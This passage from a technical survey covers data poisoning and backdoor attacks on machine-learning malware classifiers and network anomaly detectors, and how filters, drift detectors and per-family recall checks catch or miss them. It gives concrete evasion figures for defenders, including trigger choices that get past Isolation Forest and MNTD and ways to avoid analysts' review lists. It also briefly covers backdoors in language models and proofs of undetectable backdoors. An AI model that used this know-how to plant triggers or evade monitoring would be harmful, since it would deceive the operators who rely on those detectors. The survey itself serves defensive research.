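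Fetterman also points out that the text has to be readable to work, so a scanner can always find it. Its presence is a good reason to send a file to an analyst, but a poor basis for automatically labelling the file malicious. If an operator did label files that way, anyone could get a harmless program labelled as malware by adding such a sentence, which would be another case of label spoofing.

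## Screening a malware feed before training

A company can also screen the files in its feed before they reach the training set. It can admit only the files on which several models agree, or send the files least like its old data to an analyst. Because agreement filters exclude unfamiliar files and analyst review brings them in, the two methods fail against different kinds of poisoning. Researchers tested both methods in 2026.

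### Three models that must agree

Dolejš and colleagues first removed near-duplicates from a collection of Windows programs, so that almost identical copies would not appear in both the training data and the test. They then divided the remaining files into four parts to give the detector, the filter and the final test separate data. The detector's first training set contained 40% of the files, and the incoming feed, the "oracle" data for training the filter, and the holdout set contained 20% each.

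The researchers trained the filter's three models on the oracle data, and a file enters the training set only if all three agree. To create the poison, they simulated an attacker who modified malware until a stand-in detector, trained on public data, classified it as benign.

| Model | What it examines | Recall on ordinary malware | False-positive rate | Heavily modified malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
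| Distribution | Byte frequencies | 94.4% | 17.6% | 25.0% |
| Content | Strings and libraries | 89.2% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Structure | Layout of the file | 93.3% | 4.8% | 94.2% |
| At least one of the three | | | | 95.6% |

The filter stopped 95.6% of the heavily modified malware and kept 84.5% of the clean data. The structural model made almost all of the detections, and the other two models added only 1.4 points. Those two could have caught at most 43.4% on their own, so an attacker who learned to disguise a file's structure would get most of the modified malware past the filter.

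The models also tend to make mistakes on the same files. Given their accuracy on the holdout set, all three would agree on about 76% of clean files if their errors were independent, but they agreed on 84.5%. Three matching verdicts are therefore weaker evidence than three independent ones would be, as with antivirus votes.

A filter could instead compare a model's verdict with a label from antivirus software. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) studies poisoned files that exploit differences between the two, using labels from Microsoft Defender alone and from 13 products. A filter that accepts a file only when the verdict and the label agree should stop this attack, which depends on their disagreement.

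The 95.6% catch rate does not cover the most damaging poison in the experiment, which was the most lightly modified. Dolejš and colleagues describe these files as easy for the structural model to detect but do not publish a catch rate for them. Their figures imply that about 31% of the malware passed the stand-in detector before any modification, and the light modification raised this only to 32.6%. Most of this poison therefore seems to have been malware that was already hard to recognise, and its wrong label did more harm than the modification.

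Dolejš and colleagues did not retrain the detector on the filtered feed, so the effect of the poison that got through is unknown. They also tested only a single poisoning step, not repeated small ones.

### Most of the rejected files are clean

Even a filter that catches nearly all poison rejects mostly clean files when poison is rare. If π is the poisoned share of the feed, *r* the share of poison that the filter catches and *f* the share of clean files that it rejects, the poisoned share of the rejected files is

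*P* = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π))

For this filter, *r* is 0.956 and *f* is 0.155. The table applies the formula to a feed of 10,000 files.

| Poison in the feed | Poisoned files rejected | Clean files rejected | Poisoned share of rejected files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,548 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 96 | 1,535 | 5.9% |
| 5% | 478 | 1,473 | 24.5% |

When 1% of the files are poisoned, about 94% of the rejected files are clean, so a rejection is weak evidence against the file's supplier. If analysts examined a random 500 of the 1,631 rejected files, they would find about 29 of the 96 poisoned ones. The company would have to discard the other 1,131 files or admit them unchecked.

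Discarding the flagged files is safer. Only about four poisoned files would remain among the roughly 8,370 admitted, or 0.05%. But the filter would also discard 15.5% of the clean data, and that loss is unlikely to be random. Models disagree most about unusual programs, so the filter probably removes many of the new files that the company is retraining to handle.

The filter could reject a larger share of clean files in a real feed. The test feed came from the same collection as the filter's training data, whereas next month's software may differ from anything the filter has seen. Even at the measured rate, a company that receives 560,000 clean files a day would reject about 87,000 of them.

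### The threshold as a warning sign

The most damaging run could have been detected from recall and the decision threshold, but not from AUROC or the false-positive rate, as the next table shows.

| Training data | Poisoned share | Accuracy | Recall | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0% | 95.8% | 94.7% | 0.60 |
| Lightest modification | 2.85% | 92.6% | 86.0% | 0.79 |
| Four heavier modifications | 5.2–6.7% | 95.5–95.7% | 93.0–93.5% | 0.67–0.70 |

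Measuring recall requires a holdout set with correct labels, but the company can check the threshold without extra labels because it already sets one each time it trains a model. The threshold rose in all five poisoned runs, including the four in which accuracy hardly changed.

The likely reason is how the company sets the threshold. Dolejš and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.5%. If the training data contains 10,000 files labelled benign, at most 50 may score above the threshold. If an attacker then adds 285 malicious files labelled benign, the model gives most of them high scores because they resemble other malware. Each of these counts as a false positive, so the company has to raise the threshold until no more than about 50 files labelled benign score above it. Malware that scores just below the new threshold then passes as benign.

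The threshold also rose in Lan and colleagues' experiments with harmless Android apps labelled as malicious. A rise is therefore a useful warning sign for more than one kind of attack, but it can also occur without an attack. For example, a popular new installer that behaves somewhat like malware would raise the threshold. Dolejš and colleagues do not publish thresholds from clean retraining, so it is unclear how large a rise should trigger an investigation. An operator would have to record each version's threshold and learn the normal range.

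The damage may be partly reversible, because the poisoned model still ranked files about as well as before. Setting the threshold using hand-checked files instead of the feed would probably have restored much of the lost recall, while raising the false-positive rate.

### Why the holdout set needs disguised malware

Measuring recall on ordinary malware can also fail to reveal the damage. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, added disguised malware to the training data of a similar detector, varying how much they added and what share of it was labelled benign. When they added 0.5% and labelled all of it benign, the share of other disguised malware that passed as benign in a separate test rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. On the ordinary test set, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, stayed at 0.996.

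With up to 10% of the same added files mislabelled, the retrained model generally caught more disguised malware than before. With 20% or more mislabelled, it caught much less, even when the added files made up only 0.1% of the training data. That 0.1% is about twice the share of poison left after filtering in the example above (four files in 8,370), so the remaining files may still do harm.

This suggests that the rejected files could be useful. If analysts could identify the 96 poisoned ones and label them malicious, only about 4% of the attacker's files would be mislabelled, and the attack might then improve the detector. However, the share of mislabelled files at which retraining starts to harm the detector varies. The detector in this experiment had learned from only 17 malware families and found 27.5% of the malware in a more varied collection. When Košťál and Jureček repeated the test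 on that collection, the retrained model still improved with 20% of the added files mislabelled.

### Sending the strangest files to an analyst

Some systems label new files with their own predictions instead of using analysts. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) reports that one such system, DroidEvolver, quickly poisoned itself with its own labels. In the paper's tests, a detector that was never retrained missed 38% of malware on average over seven years. A detector retrained with analysts' labels for 200 well-chosen apps a month missed 9%. Human review is therefore worth keeping, but someone has to decide which files the analysts see.

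Yang and colleagues attacked two drift detectors that make this choice. One is CADE, from a different team, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*. It compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers, which places the file at a point in space. Training pulls files of the same class together and pushes the classes apart. It also requires that CADE can rebuild the original features from the short list. For a file *x* and a class *i*, the anomaly score is

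*a<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) = | *d<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) − *m<sub>i</sub>* | / *s<sub>i</sub>*

Here *d<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is the file's distance from the centre of the class, *m<sub>i</sub>* is the median distance for training files of that class, and *s<sub>i</sub>* adjusts for the scale of those distances. The drift score is the lower of the file's two anomaly scores, so a file ranks as strange only if it fits neither class. For example, a file that scores 4 for benign and 8 for malicious has a drift score of 4.

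The other detector is Transcendent, from *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020). In the version that Yang and colleagues attacked, it measures how far a file lies from the boundary between the classes. If a model judges a file benign, and 30% of the benign training files fit their class no better than this file does, the file's credibility is 0.30. If the corresponding figure for the malicious class is 2%, its confidence is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. Transcendent multiplies the two to get 0.294, and the files with the lowest products go to the analysts.

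The detectors can give different results for the same file. CADE flags a file as unusual if it is far from all known benign programs, but Transcendent treats that file as normal if it is also far from the decision boundary on the benign side.

Analysts then examine a fixed number of files from the top of the list, usually 500 of a month's 6,212 Windows files or 4,103 Android apps. The attacker's malware can therefore avoid review by looking less strange than the 500th file, which is probably easier in a month with many unusual new programs.

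These rankings have weaknesses even when nobody attacks them. Chen and colleagues found that CADE often treated new malware families as benign when most of the files were benign, as they are in real feeds. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro tested drift rankings on Android apps in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025), with budgets of 50 to 400 reviews a month. With CADE, the classifier's errors were concentrated among apps with low drift scores, which analysts would not review. They propose measuring the share of a month's errors that falls within the budget. At 400 reviews, choosing apps at random would catch about 12% of the errors on average, so a ranking is worth using only if it catches more.

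*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that a data stream can change in ways that common drift detectors miss, even though they watch the whole stream.

### A correct label on a poisoned file

Analyst review does not stop clean-label poisoning, because the analyst correctly labels the altered but harmless file "benign" and the company then trains on it. The review record may even make the file look more trustworthy than files no analyst has checked.

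An analyst could expose the attack by noting unusual inactive content, but this takes longer than reaching a verdict. Yang and colleagues assume that there are too many files for more than a rough check.

Statistical screens do not reliably remove poisoned samples. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) tested several screens on training data with 1% clean-label poison. One screen removed nearly all of some kinds of poison and almost none of others, and some of the poison it missed still produced a strong backdoor.

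### When more poison helps the defender

Yang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier classified the malware as benign and the drift detector left it out of the analysts' 500 files. By this measure, adding more poison sometimes made the attack less successful. This effect did not appear in the classifier's results alone. After retraining with 100 poisoned Windows files, it classified 87% to 100% of the malware that carried the trigger as benign, compared with 91% to 100% after retraining with 1,000.

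The decline happened because CADE must be able to rebuild each file's features. Training pulls the poisoned files towards the benign centre because they are labelled benign, but it must also keep them far enough apart to distinguish them. When there are too many poisoned files, the space near the centre runs out, and training moves files with the trigger outwards. Malware with the trigger then also lands further out, so it gets a higher drift score and an analyst is more likely to see it.

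An operator cannot rely on the average distance from the benign centre growing as an attacker adds more poisoned files. In one series of tests on Windows files, increasing the poison from 100 to 1,000 files roughly doubled the distance, from 1.15 to 2.33. But in a larger version of CADE, which described each file with 128 numbers instead of 8, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. An attacker can also avoid this effect by sending fewer files.

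The classifier's high failure rates also overstate the poison's effect. The same modification got 96% to 100% of the Windows malware past an unpoisoned classifier. With a smaller modification, poisoning raised the attack's success rate from about 72% to 87% on Android apps, but on Windows files one version of the attack succeeded less often with poisoning than without it. Yang and colleagues also added only poisoned files when they retrained the models, whereas the company would add genuine new files as well, which might change the results.

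### Trying to tell poison from drift

An earlier defence tried to separate poisoned files from those that are merely new. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, add random noise to a sample and watch how the model's output changes. If the sample contains a trigger that the model has learned, enough noise destroys the trigger and the output should change sharply. They measure the change at noise level *m* as

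*c*(*m*) = 100 × | *L*(*m*) − *L*(0) | / | *L*(0) |

where *L*(*m*) is the model's average raw score for "malicious" at that noise level. If the score moves from −4 to 5, the change is 225%.

Yudin and colleagues tested this on network traffic, using an intrusion detector they had already poisoned. To simulate drift, they left all Gmail traffic out of its training data. At a medium noise level, the output changed by about 225% for poisoned samples, 150% for Gmail and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. When they left out traffic from the Tinba botnet instead, poisoned samples still stood out, but the Tinba traffic looked the same as familiar traffic.

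The cut-off that worked best across the researchers' models was between 140% and 160%. Typical Gmail traffic was right at that level, so the method could easily have rejected legitimate new traffic as poison. An older poison detector did worse. It caught 96% of the poisoned samples but had a 72% error rate on the unfamiliar Gmail traffic. In a further test on Android apps, CADE could not separate poisoned apps from drifting ones either.

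The noise method works only if the model has already learned the trigger, so it would probably miss the first poisoned files to arrive. It is also slow, since the researchers ran the model 100 times per traffic sample at each noise level and 10,000 times per Android app.

### Making the review list harder to manipulate

Yang and colleagues assumed that the attacker's files would reach the training set. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, used photographs from CIFAR-10 to test whether an attacker could influence which samples were selected for training. Their system sent human annotators the photographs the model was least certain about. It selected 10% of the incoming photographs over ten rounds, and 0.5% of them were poisoned.

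| How the system chose photographs | Poison selected | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| By uncertainty, poison not adapted | 29.1% | 29.7% |
| By uncertainty, poison adapted to be selected | 89.4% | 43.7% |

Selecting samples by uncertainty picked more than three times as many poisoned samples as selecting at random, even when the attacker had not tried to get them selected. Poisoned samples adapted to attract selection were almost certain to be picked, and the model's accuracy on clean photographs did not drop unusually.

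The adapted attack required full access to the model. When Zhi and colleagues prepared the poison on a different model, it was selected, and the attack succeeded, only about as often as with random selection. An outsider who cannot copy the company's model may therefore gain little from adapting the poison. Keeping the model and its ranking scores private should help, although nobody has tested this on a malware feed.

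Zhi and colleagues suggest choosing some samples at random or combining several selection rules. Random selection would also address the weakness Herzog and colleagues found, because it includes files that the drift detector classifies as normal.

For example, an operator who can review 500 of 6,212 files could choose the 400 strangest and 100 of the others at random. If the others included 60 malicious files that had passed both the classifier and the drift detector, the random checks would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one. But analysts would see 100 fewer of the unfamiliar files that help most in keeping the detector up to date.

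## Watching detection family by family: hidden triggers in malware classifiers

Screening removes some poison from a feed, but the files that get through can still change what the next model detects. An operator can check for this by measuring the new model's recall separately for each malware family. This can expose an attack that makes the model miss one family's ordinary files. It works much less well against backdoors, because a family's test files normally don't contain the trigger.

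### What overall recall hides

In the earlier release test, missing a whole family of 20 files lowered overall recall by less than two points, and the drop is even smaller when the holdout set covers more families. Suppose the set contains 21 files from each of 196 families, or 4,116 files in all, and the model normally flags 95% of them. If a poisoned model misses one family completely, overall recall drops by about half a point, to 94.5%. Two equally good models, each tested on a fresh sample of that size, would typically differ by about as much through chance alone.

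Recall by family is the simplest figure to track, but a drop in a family's scores can give an earlier warning. Suppose the decision threshold is 0.60 and a family's typical score falls from 0.95 to 0.70 after retraining. The model still flags every file, so recall stays the same, but a slightly larger drop would let the family through.

Before training the model, an operator can also run a neighbour check on each family by finding the 20 training files most similar to each test file and counting those labelled benign. If the family's average rises from one to eight, someone may have added similar files with wrong labels. But harmless programs that share an installer with the malware would also raise the count, and an attacker can evade the check by disguising files so that they no longer resemble the family.

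### How many misses should raise an alarm

With 21 test files and a normal recall of 95%, a healthy family has about one miss per release, but some have more by chance. If the model's errors are independent, the probability of at least *m* misses is

*P*(*m*) = Σ<sub>*j*=*m*…21</sub> C(21, *j*) × 0.05<sup>*j*</sup> × 0.95<sup>21−*j*</sup>

where C(21, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* files from 21. For four misses this is 0.0189. Multiplied by 196 families, it gives about 3.7 false alarms at every release. The table also shows how likely each alarm is to go off when a family's true recall falls to 80%.

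| Misses needed for an alarm | Measured recall at that point | False alarms per release | Chance of noticing a fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 21 | 81% | 3.7 | 63% |
| 5 of 21 | 76% | 0.64 | 41% |
| 6 of 21 | 71% | 0.09 | 23% |

An alarm threshold of six misses produces one false alarm in about eleven releases, but the alarm goes off only when measured recall is 71% or lower. It would usually not go off if an attack raised a family's miss rate from 5% to 20%.

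Pooling the results of several releases makes the test more sensitive. Over four releases, each with 21 new files per family, an alarm set at 13 misses out of 84 would fire falsely for about 0.05 families per release. It would have an 88% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate to 80%, but only after all four releases had been affected, which would take about a month at a company that retrains weekly. Testing the same 21 files four times would add little, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. With a fixed set, comparing the old and new models' verdicts on each file is more useful.

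The false-alarm rates in the table are also too low, because files in one family share code and the model tends to miss similar files together. Suppose the 21 files are seven groups of three near-identical variants, and the model catches or misses each group as a whole. Missing two groups then means missing six files, and the strictest alarm in the table fires falsely for 8.7 families per release instead of 0.09. Operators should remove near-duplicates from the test set and base the alarm level on the variation between past releases.

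### Small families, new families and wrong names

Few real collections have 21 test files for every family. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used 14,775 malicious Android apps from 400 families, with 80% of the apps coming from the 13 largest. The other 387 families averaged fewer than eight apps each. With a third of the apps held out for testing, that leaves two or three test apps per family. If each of the 387 had two test apps and the alarm went off only when the model missed both, there would still be about one false alarm per release.

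An operator can combine small families into larger groups, for example by malware type, but a larger group can again hide the loss of a single family. If ten families with two test files each form one group, missing every file from one family adds only two misses out of 20. New families are even harder to monitor because they have no record of normal recall. A model that misses half of a new family may be poisoned, or it may not have learned the family yet.

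Normal recall also varies too much between collections for one standard figure to work. Košťál and Jureček ran a widely used Windows malware detector on two collections of undisguised malware. It flagged 73.4% of the files in the one sorted into 14 types, but only 42.1% in the one sorted into 17 families.

Wrong family names can also hide damage. Suppose 21 files from an attacked family are split evenly across three names, and each name also covers 14 files from other families. If the model misses half of the attacked family's files, each name will have about four misses, too few to trigger an alarm set at six. If all 21 files had the same name, that name would have ten or eleven misses, enough to trigger the alarm.

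The methods for assigning names allow such errors. Košťál and Jureček's family names came from the file names in a public archive. The type names came from software that splits antivirus products' detection names into words, merges equivalent terms and chooses a label statistically. The collection's creators excluded files with unclear names and families with fewer than 1,000 samples, which makes the remaining names more reliable but removes the small families that are hardest to monitor. Names can also be assigned late. Yang and colleagues used apps from 2015 and 2016 because the archive had no family names for newer ones.

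### Attacks on one group of ordinary samples

Per-family monitoring is most useful against subpopulation attacks (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2020), which target a whole group of similar samples. These attacks need no trigger, so ordinary test samples from that group reveal the damage. The flipped labels that made trucks pass as cars in the vehicle-sound experiment had the same effect.

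The researchers divided data into groups of similar samples, then added copies of one group's samples with wrong labels. In a set of 7,000 photographs of faces, adding about 38 mislabelled copies per attack raised the error rate of the five worst-affected groups by an average of 38.5 points. Accuracy on photographs outside the attacked group fell by an average of 2.9 points. The experiments did not include malware, but a malware family is a natural target for such an attack because its files resemble one another.

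Automatic cleaning gave mixed results. In one attack, activation clustering found all the mislabelled photographs, but it also deleted so many correct ones that the training set shrank by 25.7%. The damage to the attacked group fell only from 22.2 to 18.8 points. TRIM, which repeatedly retrains the model without the samples that fit it worst, removed the damage entirely for one group but increased it from 24 to 26 points for another. If the model has already learned the wrong labels, the correctly labelled samples fit worst, so TRIM deletes them.

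Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on what such cleaning can achieve. Suppose the training set has *n* samples from *k* separate groups, and the learning method decides each group's label from that group's samples alone. Then some attack that adds at most *n*/*k* samples makes the method learn a different model than it would from clean data at least half the time. For 100,000 files in 400 groups, that is at most 250 files. If the smallest group makes up a share α of the data, fewer than 2α*n* added samples suffice with probability at least 1 − e<sup>−α*n*/2</sup>. If that share is 0.01%, this means fewer than 20 files and a probability of at least 99.3%.

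The idea behind the proof is that if a family has ten files labelled malicious and the attacker adds ten similar ones labelled benign, nobody can tell from the data which ten labels are right.

The proof assumes that a model learns about each group only from that group's samples, and that the defence involves no human input. Real models also learn from other groups, and in the experiments no attacked group's accuracy fell to zero, even when the attacker added twice as many samples as the group contained. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a varied, carefully labelled validation set could reveal such an attack if the defender knows which groups to check. Measuring recall for each malware family on hand-checked files is one such test.

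### A backdoor for any malware

A backdoor can leave the verdict on every ordinary file unchanged. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) planted one that could get malware from any family classified as harmless. In this clean-label attack, they added the same trigger, a combination of feature values, to harmless programs. They chose the features using SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's verdict.

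The experiments used EMBER, a public collection of Windows files with 600,000 labelled training samples, half of them benign. In one test, the attacker could freely change eight of the 2,351 features and supply 6,000 poisoned files, 1% of the training set. The retrained model detected less than 3% of the malware carrying the most effective trigger. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so recall by family would also have looked normal.

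Changing real programs without breaking them is harder. The researchers' tool could change only 17 features, and the attack was weaker when limited to these. In a test environment, 61% to 66% of the successfully modified malware files still behaved maliciously.

They tested three ways of removing the poison. Isolation Forest splits the data at random and flags samples that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. HDBSCAN groups samples that lie close together, and spectral signatures flags the samples that deviate most from the general pattern. The table covers a model built from decision trees, with 6,000 poisoned files. The last column shows the share of malware with the trigger that the model detected, counting only files that a clean model had detected.

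| Trigger values | Cleaning method | Poisoned files removed | Benign files removed | Malware with trigger detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | None | 0 | 0 | 59.4% |
| | HDBSCAN | 3,825 | 102,251 | 74.2% |
| | Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 71.2% |
| | Isolation Forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 99.2% |
| Typical of benign files | None | 0 | 0 | 83.2% |
| | HDBSCAN | 1,607 | 115,282 | 84.3% |
| | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 79.3% |
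| | Isolation Forest | 204 | 8,927 | 83.7% |

Isolation Forest removed every poisoned file with rare values, along with about 4% of the benign files. It did so only after the researchers had reduced the data to the 32 most important features, which they assumed the attacker would use. With all the features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files. All three methods failed to detect triggers made of values typical of benign files, but these triggers also protected less malware. In 2020, it therefore seemed that an attacker had to choose between a strong trigger and a well-hidden one.

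### Later results on hiding and removing the trigger

In 2026, Utomo and colleagues got strong backdoors past screening, which shows that an attacker does not always have to choose between strength and stealth. They kept the trigger's features fixed but varied the values and which benign files carried the poison. The table shows results for recent Windows files, with a model built from decision trees and 1% poison.

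| Trigger values | Benign files poisoned | Malware with trigger missed | Poison removed by Isolation Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Chosen at random | 15.7% | 100% |
| Rare | Similar to malware | 99.1% | 100% |
| Found together in benign files | Chosen at random | 11.4% | 2.8% |
| Found together in benign files | Similar to malware | 98.9% | 10.3% |

In the last row, the screen would leave about 1,865 of 2,080 poisoned files in the training set. The share of missed malware counts only files that a clean model still detects after the trigger is added, so the misses come from the poisoning and not just from adding the trigger. The same kind of trigger was less reliable on an older collection, where it succeeded on 79.3% of the malware on average, with a standard deviation of 19 points over three runs. Utomo and colleagues changed lists of features rather than building working programs,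 so the attack may be weaker in practice.

*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more elaborate way to clean the data. The defender first reduces the data to a few influential features and groups the benign-labelled samples by similarity. The defender presumes the largest group is clean, since an attacker adds few samples, and trains a model on this group and all the malware. The defender then checks how well the model predicts the labels of the other groups, adds the best-predicted groups to the training set, and repeats the process until 80% of the groups are in. This should leave out the poisoned groups, because the model should predict their labels badly.

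On network traffic from a botnet, discarding the remaining groups reduced the attack's success rate to between 0% and 6.5%. Those groups also contained useful, unusual traffic, so the F1 score on clean data averaged between 0.86 and 0.97 across the experiments. The defender could instead keep the groups but overwrite their most influential features with values from accepted samples. That generally gave better F1 scores, from 0.91 to 0.95, but let up to 11% of attacks succeed. Triggers designed to imitate normal traffic got more poisoned samples past the defence but were less effective.

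The grouping method needs no trusted data, unlike a defence the researchers tested for comparison, which makes a neural network forget its training and then retrains it on clean samples. With clean data equal to 5% of the training set, that defence cut attack success from about 65% to 30%, and even 10% clean data did not stop the attack completely. But the grouping method assumes that everything labelled malicious is free of poison. Label spoofing, which gets harmless apps labelled as malicious, violates that assumption.

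### A backdoor for one family

A backdoor that protects all malware has a broad effect on the model, which can make it detectable. Yang and colleagues, a different team from the one that tested the drift detectors, showed this with a method called MNTD. The defender trains thousands of small models, some clean and some with random backdoors, then trains another classifier to tell the clean models from the backdoored ones by their outputs on test inputs. Against a well-hidden version of Severi and colleagues' attack, MNTD reached an AUROC of 0.919.

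Malware authors gain little from protecting other people's malware, so Yang and colleagues designed a trigger that works best in combination with features of the attacker's own family. They called the attack Jigsaw Puzzle because the trigger and the family's features must fit together. The poison was about 100 harmless, correctly labelled apps, or 0.1% of the training set. The next table shows five of the ten families tested, again counting only malware that a clean model detected.

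| Protected family | Apps in family | Missed in this family, with trigger | Missed in other families, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 48 | 97.9% | 23.4% |
| Leadbolt | 210 | 92.7% | 8.7% |
| Tencentprotect | 142 | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| Cussul | 117 | 91.6% | 66.3% |
| Airpush | 1,021 | 74.2% | 12.3% |

The attack was selective, but not perfectly. The trigger for Cussul also protected two-thirds of other families' malware, probably because Cussul's typical features are common in those families. On apps without the trigger, the poisoned models' F1 scores were between 0.923 and 0.928, compared with 0.926 for a clean model.

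None of the defences tested reliably detected Jigsaw Puzzle. MNTD reached an AUROC of 0.960 against a simple backdoor that protected any malware, but only 0.52 to 0.55 against Jigsaw Puzzle. STRIP, which mixes an app's features with those of clean apps to see whether the verdict stays the same, fell from 0.801 to below 0.5. Activation clustering marked the malware class as poisoned even in clean models.

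Neural Cleanse searches for a small set of features that makes any malware look benign. It found a set of 21 features in a clean model and sets of 20 to 28 in poisoned ones, so finding such a set does not prove that someone planted a backdoor.

Yang and colleagues then built the triggers from pieces of code taken from harmless apps. Collecting the code took 144 hours, but an attacker could reuse it. The triggers still protected 79% to 93% of the target family's malware, and MNTD still did little better than chance. These experiments split the apps at random, not by date, so they don't show how well the backdoor would work on later malware.

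### Why the family's recall stays normal

Family recall is unreliable for detecting hidden triggers because a model can learn to recognise a malware family and still miss its members when the trigger is present. In one Jigsaw Puzzle experiment, the researchers gave the defender about two-thirds of the target family's ordinary apps, correctly labelled as malicious. The backdoor still worked on 88% to nearly 100% of the family's apps that carried the trigger.

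If none of a family's 21 test files contains the trigger, the model flags about 20 of them before and after the attack, and the family's scores stay normal. The number of benign-labelled neighbours probably stays normal too, because the poisoned apps are ordinary harmless apps with a trigger and need not resemble the family. A trigger with a future date could go unnoticed in Kaspersky's spam filter in the same way.

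The alarm can work once the attacker starts using the trigger. If five files that carry it enter the family's test set and the model misses them all, those five and the usual one miss add up to the six needed for an alarm. But somebody has to identify the files as malicious first. If the company builds its test set from its own detections, the missed files will never appear in it. Family names therefore need to come from other vendors, analysts or incident reports, and even then the alarm comes after some customers have been attacked.

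An operator could try to find the trigger earlier by adding features from recent benign files to known malware and watching for a sharp drop in score. With 10,000 features, there are about 4 × 10<sup>61</sup> possible triggers of 20 features, too many to test, so the operator has to guess which features the attacker used.

Yang and colleagues considered scanning each family separately for a selective backdoor, but pointed out that an attacker could divide the family into smaller groups with different triggers. The attacker could also protect only new versions of the family. Yang and colleagues suggested removing features specific to one family from the detector, which would make it harder to protect that family alone. This might make an attack more conspicuous, but the Cussul backdoor was already broad and MNTD still missed it.

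Disguised malware is easier to add to a test set than an unknown trigger. Košťál and Jureček have published 44,347 disguised files sorted by family and 33,596 sorted by type, so an operator could measure recall on ordinary and disguised files separately. But the files imitate general evasion methods, not a particular attacker's trigger.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Better tests cannot fully solve the problem if the attacker controls the training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest training provider can deliver a backdoored model that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from an honestly trained one. The provider keeps a secret key that lets it change the model's verdict on any input by altering the input slightly.

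One construction uses digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The backdoor takes effect only when the input contains a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the key. As long as the signature scheme is secure, a customer who can only submit inputs and read the verdicts cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.

The other construction stays hidden even from a customer who can inspect the whole model and its training data. The provider follows the agreed training method but tampers with its random numbers. The proof covers certain simple types of model and depends on particular mathematical problems being too hard to solve efficiently.

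An outsider who uploads files to a malware feed controls neither the training code nor the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that data poisoning would probably fail to meet their definition, since statistical methods had already found poisoned samples. Severi and colleagues noted that security companies usually train their own models or keep control of the software. The Goldwasser result is more relevant to a company that buys a finished model or whose training server has been compromised.

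Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss removing a backdoor without detecting it. A customer could require proof that the provider followed the training method, and supply the random numbers used in training. This makes training more expensive and doesn't help a customer who relies on the provider to choose the method. The signature backdoor can survive further training of the delivered model. Adding random noise to each input can disable a trigger if the noise is larger than the changes the trigger makes. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and too much noise makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs.

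*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can influence the model only through labels cannot hide a backdoor cryptographically. The attacker has to use labelled examples to teach the model which inputs contain the trigger, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too complex for the defender to learn efficiently, the model cannot learn it from the attacker's examples either. In experiments on four language models, the attack and the defender's attempt to reconstruct the rule both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem is to solve.

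The proof does not cover Severi and colleagues' attack or Jigsaw Puzzle, because both put information into the samples' features and leave the labels correct. The defender also needs full access to the model and examples of inputs that activate the backdoor. A malware company would usually get those examples from an incident, so it would have to keep the missed files and identify which ones carried the trigger.

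## Slow poisoning of network and industrial anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm when new activity differs too much from it. It needs no malicious samples for training, which makes it popular on computer networks and in industrial plants, where normal data is plentiful and the next attack may be new. Normal activity changes over time, so operators retrain the detector on recent data. A common safeguard is to leave out data that raised an alarm.

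An attacker can get around this safeguard by sending data that is slightly unusual but raises no alarm. After the detector learns from it, slightly more unusual data also passes, and many small steps can add up to a large shift. Researchers call this a boiling-frog attack, after the fable of a frog that doesn't notice water heating slowly. Without a cap on the attacker's share of the training data, the shift grows with every round. In theory, a firm cap limits the total shift however long the attack lasts.

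### Three weeks of extra traffic on a backbone network

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) used traffic records from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 sites, to test a gradual attack. The records gave the traffic volume on 54 links every five minutes, or 2,016 measurements per link each week.

The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a data set. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so four patterns were enough to describe normal traffic. The detector subtracted these patterns from each new measurement and raised an alarm if the remainder was large.

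The attacker wanted to flood one route through the network without setting off an alarm. In the weeks before the flood, the attacker, who controlled the site where the route began, sent extra traffic of varying volume along it. PCA captures the largest variation in its training data, so the retrained detector treated variation on that route as normal. The flood then left a smaller remainder outside the normal pattern and was less likely to set off an alarm.

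| Extra traffic on the route before the flood | Chance that the detector misses the flood |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| About 4%, for one week | 8% |
| About 10%, for one week | 24% |
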